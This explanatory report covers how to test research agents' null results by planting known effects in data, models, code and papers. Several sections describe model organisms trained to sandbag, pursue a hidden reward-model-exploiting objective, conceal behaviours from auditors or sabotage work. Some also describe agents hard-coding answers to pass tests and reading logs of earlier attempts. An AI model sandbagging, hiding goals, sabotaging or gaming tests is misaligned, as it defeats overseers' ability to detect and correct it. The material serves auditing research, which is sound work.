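A planted effect can be too easy to find, or can disturb the pipeline in ways that a real effect would not. In their 2013 experiment, Christiansen and colleagues packed the transits unusually close together to get more tests out of 89 days. The crowding affected the pipeline, and they typically had to exclude 20–30% of the stars on each section of the camera. They also planted transits in every star, which would have distorted the correction for shared disturbances, which the software calculates from the stars themselves, so they took that correction from an earlier run without plants. An agent's pipeline has the same weakness if it calculates averages, scales or outlier limits from the whole data set. The remedy is to plant the effect in only as many records as a real effect would touch, and to make extra copies of the data for more trials.

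Realistic controls are harder to build when the data are biased. Health records used to study drug side effects are biased because doctors do not prescribe drugs at random. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie et al., 2018) compares treatments for depression and tests its method on questions with known answers. Its negative controls are outcomes that no depression treatment causes, such as an ingrown nail. Some antidepressants may still be associated with ingrown nails, because doctors prescribe them mainly to elderly people, who have the condition more often. A sound analysis has to adjust for age and find no effect. This is a more demanding negative control than a shuffled copy of the data, because shuffling removes the link between age and treatment.

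Because real positive controls are scarce, Schuemie and colleagues built synthetic ones from negative controls. According to *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, the method starts with a statistical model that predicts who is likely to have the outcome. The researchers then resample the people with the highest predicted probability and add them to the treated group. This makes the outcome more common among treated patients, and the extra cases occur in the kind of people who tend to have it. If the extra cases were scattered at random, factors such as age would not predict them, and the planted effect would be easier to analyse than a real side effect.

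The model can use only what the records contain. Suppose frail patients are more likely both to get the drug and to have the outcome, but nobody recorded frailty. Real cases would be more common among frail patients, while the added cases would follow only recorded traits such as age. Recovering the synthetic effect therefore does not show that the analysis can correct for an unmeasured confounder, which is a hidden common cause like frailty. The added cases may also lack the traces that real ones leave elsewhere in the records. A real heart attack, for example, leads to scans, prescriptions and follow-up visits, and an analysis that relies on those would miss a heart attack added as a single code.

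Both limits apply to the coding-assistant logs. If experience affects how long tasks take and the logs do not record it, editing the end times cannot reproduce its influence on a real effect. If an edit makes a task end ten minutes early but the log still lists commands run in those ten minutes, the log is inconsistent. The person planting the effect should change the related fields together or choose an effect that involves few of them.

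Laboratories sometimes mix the planted material into the sample itself, so they don't need a separate copy. In RNA sequencing, which measures how active genes are, technicians add a known quantity of RNA with a known sequence while they prepare the sample. These spike-ins go through the machine in the same run as the sample's own RNA, so they also reveal faults that affect only that run. A person checking an agent can similarly add a few artificial variables with known effects to the real data set, provided they remove these variables before anyone uses the results.

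### What agents found in planted data

*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of research agents on planted data. It simulated 20 biobanks, which are collections of genetic and health data from many people. Each had health records and measurements of 2,941 proteins for 54,000 participants, and heart scans for a fifth of them. In 19 of the biobanks, between two and six proteins caused heart disease. Other proteins only appeared to cause it, for instance because the disease raised their levels or because they rose with body weight, which also made the disease worse. The proteins had anonymous labels, so the agents could not look up or remember the answer.

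Nine models worked as agents on every biobank under three budgets, for a total of 540 attempts. Each agent had to work out a measure of the disease from the raw data, name the proteins that cause it and say whether a drug should raise or lower each one. With the two larger budgets, it could also buy simulated experiments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, each finding 64% of the causal proteins on average, while Sonnet 5 found 35%. About a third of the proteins those two leaders named were wrong. A reader would probably conclude that a protein missing from an agent's list does not matter, even though the agent has not reported a null result for it.

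Although the average was 64%, the agents failed almost completely on one kind of effect. In 15 biobanks, Margolis and colleagues planted a protein that had little effect on the disease at first but a strong effect over five years, and paired it with a harmless protein that tracked the later disease. None of the 413 experiments the agents bought tested either protein in any of these pairs. The agents named a slow-acting protein as a cause in one of 405 attempts.

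The agents usually bought an experiment that could have revealed these effects, but they never ran it on the right proteins. Of the 413 experiments, 377 were of the more expensive kind, which lowered a protein's level and followed the effect for five years. The cheaper kind, on cells, measured only the early effect and would have missed a slow-acting protein. More money did not help the leading agents either. With the largest budget, they found 65% and 60% of the causal proteins, about the same as with no experiments.

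Agents sometimes misused the results of experiments they had ordered. They received at least one result in 143 attempts and misread its format in 16 of these (11%), mostly when the agent was a smaller model. In another 19 attempts, the agent's later code never referred to the result, usually because the agent had ordered the experiment and submitted its final answer in the same turn. Three of the smaller models named a total of 25 proteins as causes even though an experiment had shown that lowering them did nothing. Rerunning an agent's code on planted data would not catch such mistakes, so the agent also has to read the new output and write its conclusion again.

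Models sometimes reached a correct answer through unsound work. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each found the exact set of causal proteins in one attempt, but they had only screened for correlations and had hard-coded some of the required labels instead of working them out. Before counting a planted effect as detected, the person checking the experiment should look in the logs for the analysis that found it.

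The simulation had faults too. In 14 of the 20 biobanks, a bug gave the follow-up heart scans the shape of the wrong disease. In nine of these, the slow-acting protein's effect appeared mainly on follow-up scans, so even a careful agent might not have been able to see it. But the bug can explain only a few of the failures, because agents opened follow-up scans in 39 of the 540 attempts. The simulated experiments also contained a clue that real ones would not, because lowering a protein that did not cause the disease changed the results by exactly zero, except in one deliberately planted trap.

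As a next step, Margolis and colleagues propose to plant known effects in real biobank data, following the Kepler method. Shuffled copies and harmless planted proteins would serve as negative controls. Using real data would replace simulated noise with real noise, although the planted effects would still be artificial.

In June 2026, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research, planted invented laws of nature in simulated worlds. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, each with about five laws that do not hold on Earth. An agent system called Albert could use between three and six simulated instruments in each world and had up to 24 hours to discover the laws. Invented laws solve the problem of memory differently from anonymous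 labels, because an agent that relies on what it knows about real chemistry will be wrong.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash as its model, Albert found every law in the causal world but only two in chemistry. With GPT-5.5, it found all five in chemistry and missed one in the causal world. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three laws, and some laws were missed by every model ARIA tried. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that scores rose markedly over the preceding six months. Several of the worlds had little or no random noise, so small samples probably don't explain the missed laws there. Albert may never have tried the experiment that would have revealed them, or may have misread the result.

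The scoring makes the agents look better than they are in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and kept the best run. In a world with a single law, an agent that finds it in 40% of its runs would get full marks 78% of the time. Rowstron and Chadha also didn't deduct points for false laws, so an agent that reported three real laws and two false ones scored the same as one that reported only the three real ones. In early runs, some agents read the logs of previous attempts, and the researchers then blocked access to them. When a check uses planted effects, the agent should not have access to the logs of other trials or to the unplanted copy of the data, since comparing the two copies would reveal the plant.

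Neither test measures how often agents report an effect when none exists. ARIA's worlds all contained laws to find. *DrugTargetWorld* included one biobank in which no protein caused the disease, but agents were given the same instructions there as elsewhere, which said that a small number of proteins did. An agent that named a protein there may only have been following its instructions. A fairer test would use about as many data sets without an effect as with one, and would ask whether there is an effect without suggesting that there must be.

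## Planting a known property in a model

Research agents often study other AI models, for example to find out whether a model favours one group of people, pursues a hidden goal or relies on a particular internal mechanism. As with the medical-cost experiment described earlier, planted data can test the agent's code and statistics, but testing its prompts requires a model known to have the property being studied.

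Researchers usually plant a property in a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. To check an agent's null result, someone trains a copy of the model to have the property and confirms by a separate method that it does. The agent then receives altered and unaltered copies without labels, and the person counts its correct findings and false alarms. Because the property is in place before the agent writes its first prompt, this tests the agent's prompts, scoring, statistics and conclusion together.

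### Making the altered copy and confirming the property

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. One bias made the model prefer lower doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they generated 1,500 medical questions containing the trigger (an Asian patient, for the dosing bias) and trained the model to choose the biased answer. They also trained it to choose the original answer on another 500 questions that left the trigger out. Without these contrast cases, a model may learn to recommend low doses for everyone.

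It also helps to train a neutral copy on the same questions with the original answers throughout. Fine-tuning has side effects, such as shorter answers or a different layout. If the agent compared the altered copy with the untouched original, it could tell them apart by these side effects without detecting the bias.

The person then has to confirm that the training worked, using questions that appear in neither the training set nor the agent's experiment. Otherwise, if the agent finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed the bias or the copy never had one. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested each copy with and without the trigger, and kept only those that chose the biased answer often with the trigger and rarely without it.

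Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, is harder to confirm because a weak score may reflect a weak model. To solve this, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more and the gain was statistically significant over 100 questions. Because the password contained no information about the answers, the gain had to come from an ability the model already had.

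Training sometimes works only partly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained three models, each to serve a different authority: the automatic grader, OpenAI's leadership or the user. When questioned directly, the model trained to serve the user still named the grader in 5% of its answers and the leadership in 7%. The other two models named a wrong authority in at most 1% and 2% of answers. If an agent reported that the grader still influenced the "user" model, it might well be right, so the person checking the agent's work should not count the report as a false alarm.

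The training can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 published models that each followed a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and the models could give no reason when asked to explain a decision. An agent might fail to find the rule in such a model but find it easily in one that could still explain itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace repaired much of the damage by retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They recommend testing every altered copy for general knowledge, ordinary conversation and natural-looking reasoning, as well as for the planted behaviour.

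### Varying the strength of the property

Planted properties, like planted effects, should come in several strengths. The usual way to weaken one is to reduce the share of training examples that carry it. For the dosage bias, someone could train five copies on the same 1,500 questions about Asian patients, with the biased answer given to 100%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 0% of them. A copy trained on biased answers to 20% of these questions may not give biased answers 20% of the time, so the detection curve should plot the agent's success against the bias measured in each trained copy.

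A cheaper method needs only one training run. The person averages the weights of the altered copy with those of the original, giving the altered copy a share *q*:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × altered weights

At *q* = 1 the model is the altered copy, and at *q* = 0 it is the original. Wang, Bau and Wallace varied *q* using a copy that favoured aggressive treatment for young patients. The altered copy chose the biased answer in 72% of the relevant cases, and the rate stayed about the same (74–76%) as *q* fell to 0.8. It dropped below the level they required only when *q* was 0.6 or less. Halving *q* therefore need not halve the bias, and this method too requires measuring every copy.

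Merging also affected accuracy on medical questions, which was 82% of the original model's in the fully altered copy and as much as 97% in merged copies. The most biased copies may therefore also be the least accurate, and an agent that only notices poor medical answers would seem to get better at detecting bias as the bias grows. Reading the reason the agent gives for each finding guards against this.

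The strength of a planted effect depends on how often it occurs and how large it is when it does. A model that lowers every dose by 1% has the same average effect as a model that lowers one dose in a hundred to zero, but a small sample will usually contain no example of the second effect. The person should plant the kind of effect that the agent's null result is supposed to rule out.

### Searching for a hidden objective

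The best-known test of this kind is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in March 2025. One group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained in two stages. The first stage trained it on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places. The second stage rewarded it for acting on most of these biases and for hiding the objective. The trainers left five biases out of the second stage, which gave them a separate way to check that the objective had been planted. If the model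 acted on those five as well, it had probably learned a general objective of pleasing the reward model, and not just a list of habits.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer. Software agents can repeat it any number of times without remembering the answer, so Anthropic built three kinds of auditing agent and tested them on planted properties. It published the results in July 2025 as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

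The first agent investigated the same model as the human teams, using conversation, training data and interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal workings. Single runs found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A single run's report that the model had no hidden objective would therefore have been very weak evidence, because 87% of runs missed the planted one. The same report from the combined version would be better evidence, though that version still missed the objective more than half the time.

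How well pooling works depends on more than the number of runs. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. But the agent combining them must still recognise the right finding among the wrong ones, and the runs may share mistakes. Anthropic's agents, for example, tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Anyone checking a null result from pooled runs should plant a known property, repeat the entire pooled procedure and count only its final answer. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's success rates may not hold for other models.

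Anthropic's second agent did work closer to an ordinary experiment. It received a description of a behaviour, then designed, coded, ran and analysed a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so a null result for one of those would deserve much less trust than the 88% average suggests. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

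### AuditBench and the effect of training method

A single planted model can't show how much an agent's success depends on how the behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. They tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 showed it more strongly than the original model, Llama 3.3 70B.

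To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrated it. To teach concealment, they collected conversations in which the model had revealed its behaviour and rewrote the revealing answers. One version of this concealment training used only the rewritten answers, and the other also penalised the revealing ones.

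An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. On average, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method. The behaviours and the agent were the same in both cases, so testing only on the first kind of model would have overestimated the agent's sensitivity on the second kind by more than a factor of two.

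Success also depended on the behaviour and the tools:

| Planted behaviour | Runs that found it through conversation alone | Runs that found it with an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with summaries of automated test conversations |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with the same summaries |
| Argues against AI regulation (version trained on documents, with weaker concealment) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with a tool that lists active internal features |

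The first row shows that an extra tool can reduce sensitivity. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and many of the questions they did ask were about ideas from the summaries. A tool can also work well on its own and still not help, because agents can fail to use good evidence. For example, some models wrote code that passed a programming test by hard-coding the expected results. The internal features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

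AuditBench measures detection but not false alarms. Each run ended with ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success even if the other nine were wrong. All 56 models had something to find, as did ARIA's virtual worlds. To check a null result, the person should include copies of the model without the plant and ask for a single verdict on each copy, with "nothing found" as a possible answer. A finding that differs from the plant still needs checking, because the original model may have odd behaviours of its own.

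### Unaltered copies and false alarms

The password experiment shows that when a test includes models behaving normally, investigators can mistake them for sandbaggers. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two sandbaggers and three that performed normally. It also taught models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In 160 person-hours, a second team recognised one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three normal models of sandbagging.

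If only the sandbaggers were counted, the result would be that the auditors found one of two. Their verdicts on the benign models suggest that this success reflected little more than a readiness to accuse. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. A single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but training sometimes improved the benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and a handful of models cannot establish a detection rate.

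AI companies face the same problem when they audit a new model before releasing it, because an audit that finds no serious misbehaviour is a null result. Anthropic publishes findings from such audits in the system cards that accompany its new models. In January 2026 it tested its audit on deliberately altered models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to evade an audit. They also included two benign versions with similar knowledge of the company.

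An automated agent tested all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five correctly. The agent's own summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. An audit that relies on the automated summary alone is therefore much less sensitive than the researcher's result suggests.

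Both benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. If Treutlein and colleagues had used the released version for comparison, the automated scores alone would have separated all three saboteurs from it, and the agent would have looked far better than it was. This is a strong argument for using neutral copies that have been through similar training. The test also does not show whether the agent could catch subtler sabotage. A model that makes its work only slightly worse, or behaves well whenever it suspects a test, would be harder to catch.

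### Whether planted properties are easier or harder to find

The main objection to these tests is that a property trained into a model on purpose may not resemble one that emerged in ordinary training. If planted properties are easier to find, the agent's success with them overstates how well it would find natural ones.

The strongest evidence that planted properties are easier to find comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave 33 fine-tuned models and their originals the same random web text and compared their activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences pointed to words about cooking. An agent with these differences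 and five questions identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no access to the differences. The broader training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to narrow training data and recommend mixing in unrelated text. For every 10 training documents, they added 1 to 20 passages of ordinary text. Even the smallest amount greatly reduced the traces, and with one passage per document the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. But the extra text could also weaken the planted property. In a small Llama model, the smallest amount removed the traces but also reduced the model's acceptance of the false facts.

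Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data without a specific need. In all six of their comparisons, the chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, because the model picked up the style of the added conversations, such as bullet lists. Their medical models already had almost no readable traces, so the extra data had little to remove. This advice conflicts less than it seems to with the recommendation from Minder and colleagues, because they added general web text to models trained on documents. It makes sense to look for traces first and add data only if there are some.

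Other evidence suggests that a planted property can be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can make a model underperform without reasoning about it, which leaves nothing suspicious in its written reasoning. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to restore its performance, whereas a password-locked model recovers after one demonstration.

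Damage from training can also hide a plant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless quirks by different methods and found that the results of interpretability tools depended strongly on the planting method. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of these models. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). In their own medical models, the relationship had no consistent direction. A similar tool revealed more in models with the racial bias when their medical accuracy was better, but less in models with a gender bias when they were better at conversation.

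Even two plants with the same objective can differ in how often a probe reveals them. In one probe from the original auditing game, the model completed a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, and 11.4% of the completions revealed something about the biases. The rate was close to zero in the replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, which used another base model and a simpler training method.

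More realistic plants may narrow the gap. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes models trained on documents and demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. These models kept almost all their capabilities, and their preferences lost less consistency than those of earlier altered models. A comparison with the original model would still show one suspicious change, a higher score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests.

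When an agent reports a null, whether planted biases overstate or understate its sensitivity depends on its tools. Reading activation differences requires a second model for comparison, so the traces that Minder and colleagues found don't help an agent that can only converse with one model. The agent should have exactly the access it had in the original experiment, and the plants should come from at least two training methods. If the agent misses an obvious bias that the model wasn't trained to conceal, its null is very weak evidence. If it finds such biases, its null is stronger evidence that the model has no equally open biases, but the agent's sensitivity to natural biases remains uncertain.

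### Planting an internal mechanism

Some agents study how a model computes its answer and report that a certain component plays no part. A person checking this claim needs a network whose complete circuit, the set of components that carry out a computation, is known. Nobody knows the complete circuit for any task in an ordinary language model, so nobody can tell what an agent's method missed there.

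*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For example, a programmer can write a short program that calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiler produces a network that does this, and the programmer knows which component performs each step. The agent then runs its circuit-finding code on the network without seeing the program. Its sensitivity is the share of the true components that it finds, and any other components it names are false alarms.

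However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, and a method may succeed only because of this. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that are somewhat more realistic. They are ordinary networks trained to follow known circuits, many of them generated by Tracr. The training repeatedly replaces a component's activations with those from a different input, and adjusts the network until its output changes as the known circuit's would. It also adjusts the components outside the circuit so that they have no effect on the output.

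On the benchmark, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those that affect the output, while subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off. The benchmark could not distinguish ACDC from a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. If an agent used subnetwork probing and reported that a component was irrelevant, it would be reasonable to repeat the analysis with ACDC.

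Each InterpBench network is very small and contains only one circuit, whereas a language model performs many tasks with overlapping components. A method that fails on these networks will probably fail on a large model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it will work on one. The networks and their circuits are also public, so the answers may be in an agent's training data. Writing a new program and training a new network on it avoids this problem, and networks this small take little compute to train.

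## Planting bugs in code and errors in reports

A person checking an agent's null result can also alter the experiment's code. They can plant a bug to see whether the agent's own checks would catch a fault that hides a real effect. They can also make the experiment worse on purpose, for example by halving the training data, to see whether the scores can change at all. The agent should catch the bug, but it has nothing to catch when the data is halved, because training on less data is a treatment known to do harm.

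### Testing the agent's checks with a planted bug

In the duplicate-filter experiment, the original code might look like this:

```python
docs = load_documents(path)
if config.remove_duplicates:
    docs = drop_duplicates(docs)
train(model, docs)
```

The copy with a planted bug differs in one line:

```python
docs = load_documents(path)
if config.remove_duplicates:
    drop_duplicates(docs)
train(model, docs)
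```

The function returns a shortened list of documents, and the altered line discards it. The setting is still on, the function still runs, and a log message counting the removed duplicates would still look right. But the model trains on every document, so the experiment finds no effect.

The check then goes as follows:

1. Copy the project and choose a fault that could have caused this particular null, for instance from the table of weak points given earlier. Plant one bug per copy, because a second bug might crash the run before the first one matters.
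2. Make sure the altered code runs without errors and contains no comment or odd name that gives the bug away.
3. Confirm that the bug hides an effect. Here, plant a large batch of duplicates in the training data and check that the filter's gain disappears in the altered copy.
4. Start the agent afresh and have it repeat every check that the original code went through, such as unit tests, trial runs and AI code review.
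5. Count the bug as caught only if a check stops the run or the agent identifies the fault. A remark that "data processing should be verified" doesn't count.
6. Put unaltered copies through the same checks and count the false alarms, which were frequent with Zhou's AI code reviewer.

If the checks catch 18 of 20 such bugs but find nothing wrong with the original code, the original probably has no bug of that kind. If they catch only 5 of 20, finding nothing wrong is weak evidence, and someone has to inspect the filter by hand. A missed bug can show how to improve the checks. In this example, the script could count the documents immediately before training and stop if the filter has not reduced the number. Testing the improved check requires new bugs, since the agent may have written it to catch only the old one.

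### Testing the metric by making the model worse

A deliberate degradation can be just as small a change. The original line loads all the documents:

```python
docs = load_documents(path)
```

The altered line keeps every second one:

```python
docs = load_documents(path)[::2]
```

The person trains the normal and the degraded model several times each, with different random seeds, and scores them all with the agent's unchanged script. If the degraded models score lower, and the drop is clearly larger than the usual gap between seeds, the metric can detect a loss of that size.

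If the scores stay the same, the first thing to rule out is that the degradation did no harm. Many training scripts stop after a fixed number of steps, so a run that normally reads only 40% of its documents will read just as many after someone halves the collection, and the model will be about as good as before. Halving the number of training steps is a better choice in that case. It also helps if earlier runs, measured in some other way, have shown that the chosen change does damage.

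The next step is to test a more drastically degraded model, one with random weights, which should score no better than guessing. If it scores as well as the trained model, the scoring is broken or the script is loading the wrong model. This test would have exposed the scoring function in *AIRA_2* that always gave a perfect score. If the random model scores far lower but the half-data model does not, the metric works but may be too coarse to detect small differences, or there may be too few questions.

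A degradation can only show that scores can fall. Suppose the normal model answers 98% of the questions correctly and the half-data model 90%. The score drops by eight points, but no treatment could raise the normal model's score by more than two. An agent looking for improvements would need harder questions. A degradation also doesn't test the code for the treatment itself, so it wouldn't reveal a filter that never ran.

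### Estimating how many bugs remain

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in a program to estimate how many real bugs it still contains. In this method, called error seeding, someone adds a known number of bugs, and testers search for bugs without knowing which ones were planted. The share of planted bugs they find is an estimate of the share of real bugs they find.

Suppose someone seeds 20 bugs in an agent's code, and the agent's checks find 15 of them along with 9 real bugs. The checks found 15/20, or 75%, of the seeded bugs. If they also found 75% of the real ones, then:

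estimated real bugs = 9 × 20 / 15 = 12

Since the checks have already found 9 of these, about 3 remain.

The calculation assumes that seeded and real bugs are equally easy to find. If real bugs are only half as easy to find, the checks caught 37.5% of them, so the program started with 24 and still has 15. The small sample adds uncertainty, because finding 15 of 20 seeded bugs is compatible with a true detection rate from about 51% to 91%. That range alone would put the total number of real bugs between roughly 10 and 18.

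Mills's formula also fails when the checks find no real bugs, which is the case that matters most for a null result. The estimate is then zero, even if the checks found only 4 of the 20 seeded bugs, so an agent with very poor checks would seem to have flawless code. When the agent reports that it found nothing wrong, the useful figure is the share of seeded bugs it caught. Even a low count of remaining bugs is not very reassuring, because a single bug in the right place can hide an effect.

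### Mutation testing

Mutation testing plants bugs automatically. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change. *Killed any mutants lately?* (kqr, 2026) gives examples such as turning a plus into a minus, deleting a function call, replacing one constant with another or skipping a check for empty input. The program then runs the existing tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the tests have a gap.

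CS SYD's *Announcing Mutation Testing in Haskell* (2026) illustrates this with a game function that lets a wizard cast a fireball at level 5 or above with at least 10 mana. Three reasonable-looking tests try a powerful wizard with 50 mana, a powerful one with none and a weak one with 10. All three still pass when a mutant changes "at least 10" to "more than 10", because none tries a powerful wizard with exactly 10. Adding that case catches the mutant. An agent's code for excluding data has the same kind of boundary when, for example, it drops every task longer than an hour.

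The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant changes the code but not what the program does. For example, running the duplicate filter twice makes no difference, since the second pass has nothing left to remove. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so it should be left out of the score. If a tool makes 200 mutants, 10 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 152, the score is 152/190, or 80%. No general method can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone has to look through the survivors. Equivalent mutants are rarely why scores are low, though. kqr reports that the tests for every real codebase they tried killed fewer than about 40% of mutants.

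A mutation score is only useful if tests that kill mutants also catch real bugs. René Just and colleagues tested this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more of the real faults, even when they ran the same share of the code. For 73% of the faults, adding a test that exposed the fault also killed additional mutants. Most of the remaining faults came from a wrong or unsuitable algorithm, which small code edits can't reproduce.

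Mike Papadakis and colleagues replied in 2018 that test suite size explained much of the correlation, since a larger suite catches more mutants and more real faults. Among suites of equal size, the mutation score only weakly predicted whether a suite would detect real faults. The suites with the highest scores still caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Mutants are therefore a good way to find gaps in an agent's checks, but a score of 80% does not mean the checks would catch 80% of the agent's real bugs.

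A project's history can supply more realistic bugs. kqr suggests finding small changes that fixed a bug and reversing them. An agent's logs are a good place to look. For instance, undoing Kimi K3's repair of its SOAP optimiser would restore a fault that made a method look far worse than it was. Agents can also write the bugs, and Antithesis' *Why we taught agents to break distributed safety properties* (2026) describes doing this to check AI-written tests of distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. It seems wise to have one model write the bugs and another look for them, because a model may overlook the kinds of fault it would not think to plant.

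Another option is to tell the research agent to use mutation testing itself. Dan Luu tested instructions of this kind in August 2026 in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol had to write software for Zstd, a compression format, under 26 prompts. One prompt named mutation testing, others named other techniques, and one gave no extra instructions. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how often the software passed every hidden test.

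No technique stood out, and agents without extra instructions did well above average. The agents mostly used the named techniques superficially. In one case, an agent tested a feature that handles four streams of data by giving it four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the code mixed them up. Luu later repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*. The newer agents used the techniques more effectively, but over 99% of their Zstd programs were already fully correct at medium effort, which left almost no room for a technique to help. Software for a fixed standard is also easier to check than an experiment with an unknown answer. When an agent says it has used mutation testing, the person checking it should ask for the list of mutants and look at the ones that survived.

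### What AI checkers find in reports with planted errors

People increasingly use AI systems to check the papers that research agents write. When a checker finds no errors, that is also a null result, and errors planted in the papers serve as positive controls.

Two economists at the University of Zurich, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), report the highest detection rate so far in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Between January and April 2026, their project used AI systems to write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far more than people could check by hand. To find out which AI verifiers they could trust, they built a catalogue of research errors, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and a benchmark based on it. The main measure is recall, or sensitivity, which is the share of known errors that a verifier finds. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found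 around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

That 99% applies only to papers with one error each, and only to the kinds of error in the catalogue. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as a flawed paper by an agent often will. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this with pairs of errors, on a smaller selection of verifiers that did not yet include every recent model. Anyone using planted errors to test a checker should therefore prepare some copies with one error and some with several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the verifiers' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when human review is unnecessary.

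A verifier's recall does not show its precision, the share of its findings that are correct. An expert judged the findings of Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when the test began. Codex 5.6 Sol had 99% recall, but its precision is unknown and could be higher or lower than that of Codex 5.5. This makes the verdict on the 1,000 AI-written papers hard to interpret. An AI verifier found errors in all of them and severe errors in 842, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). The papers may well be that bad, but a verifier that finds errors in every paper cannot identify a sound one, however high its recall. Someone still has to judge whether each error it reports could have produced the null result.

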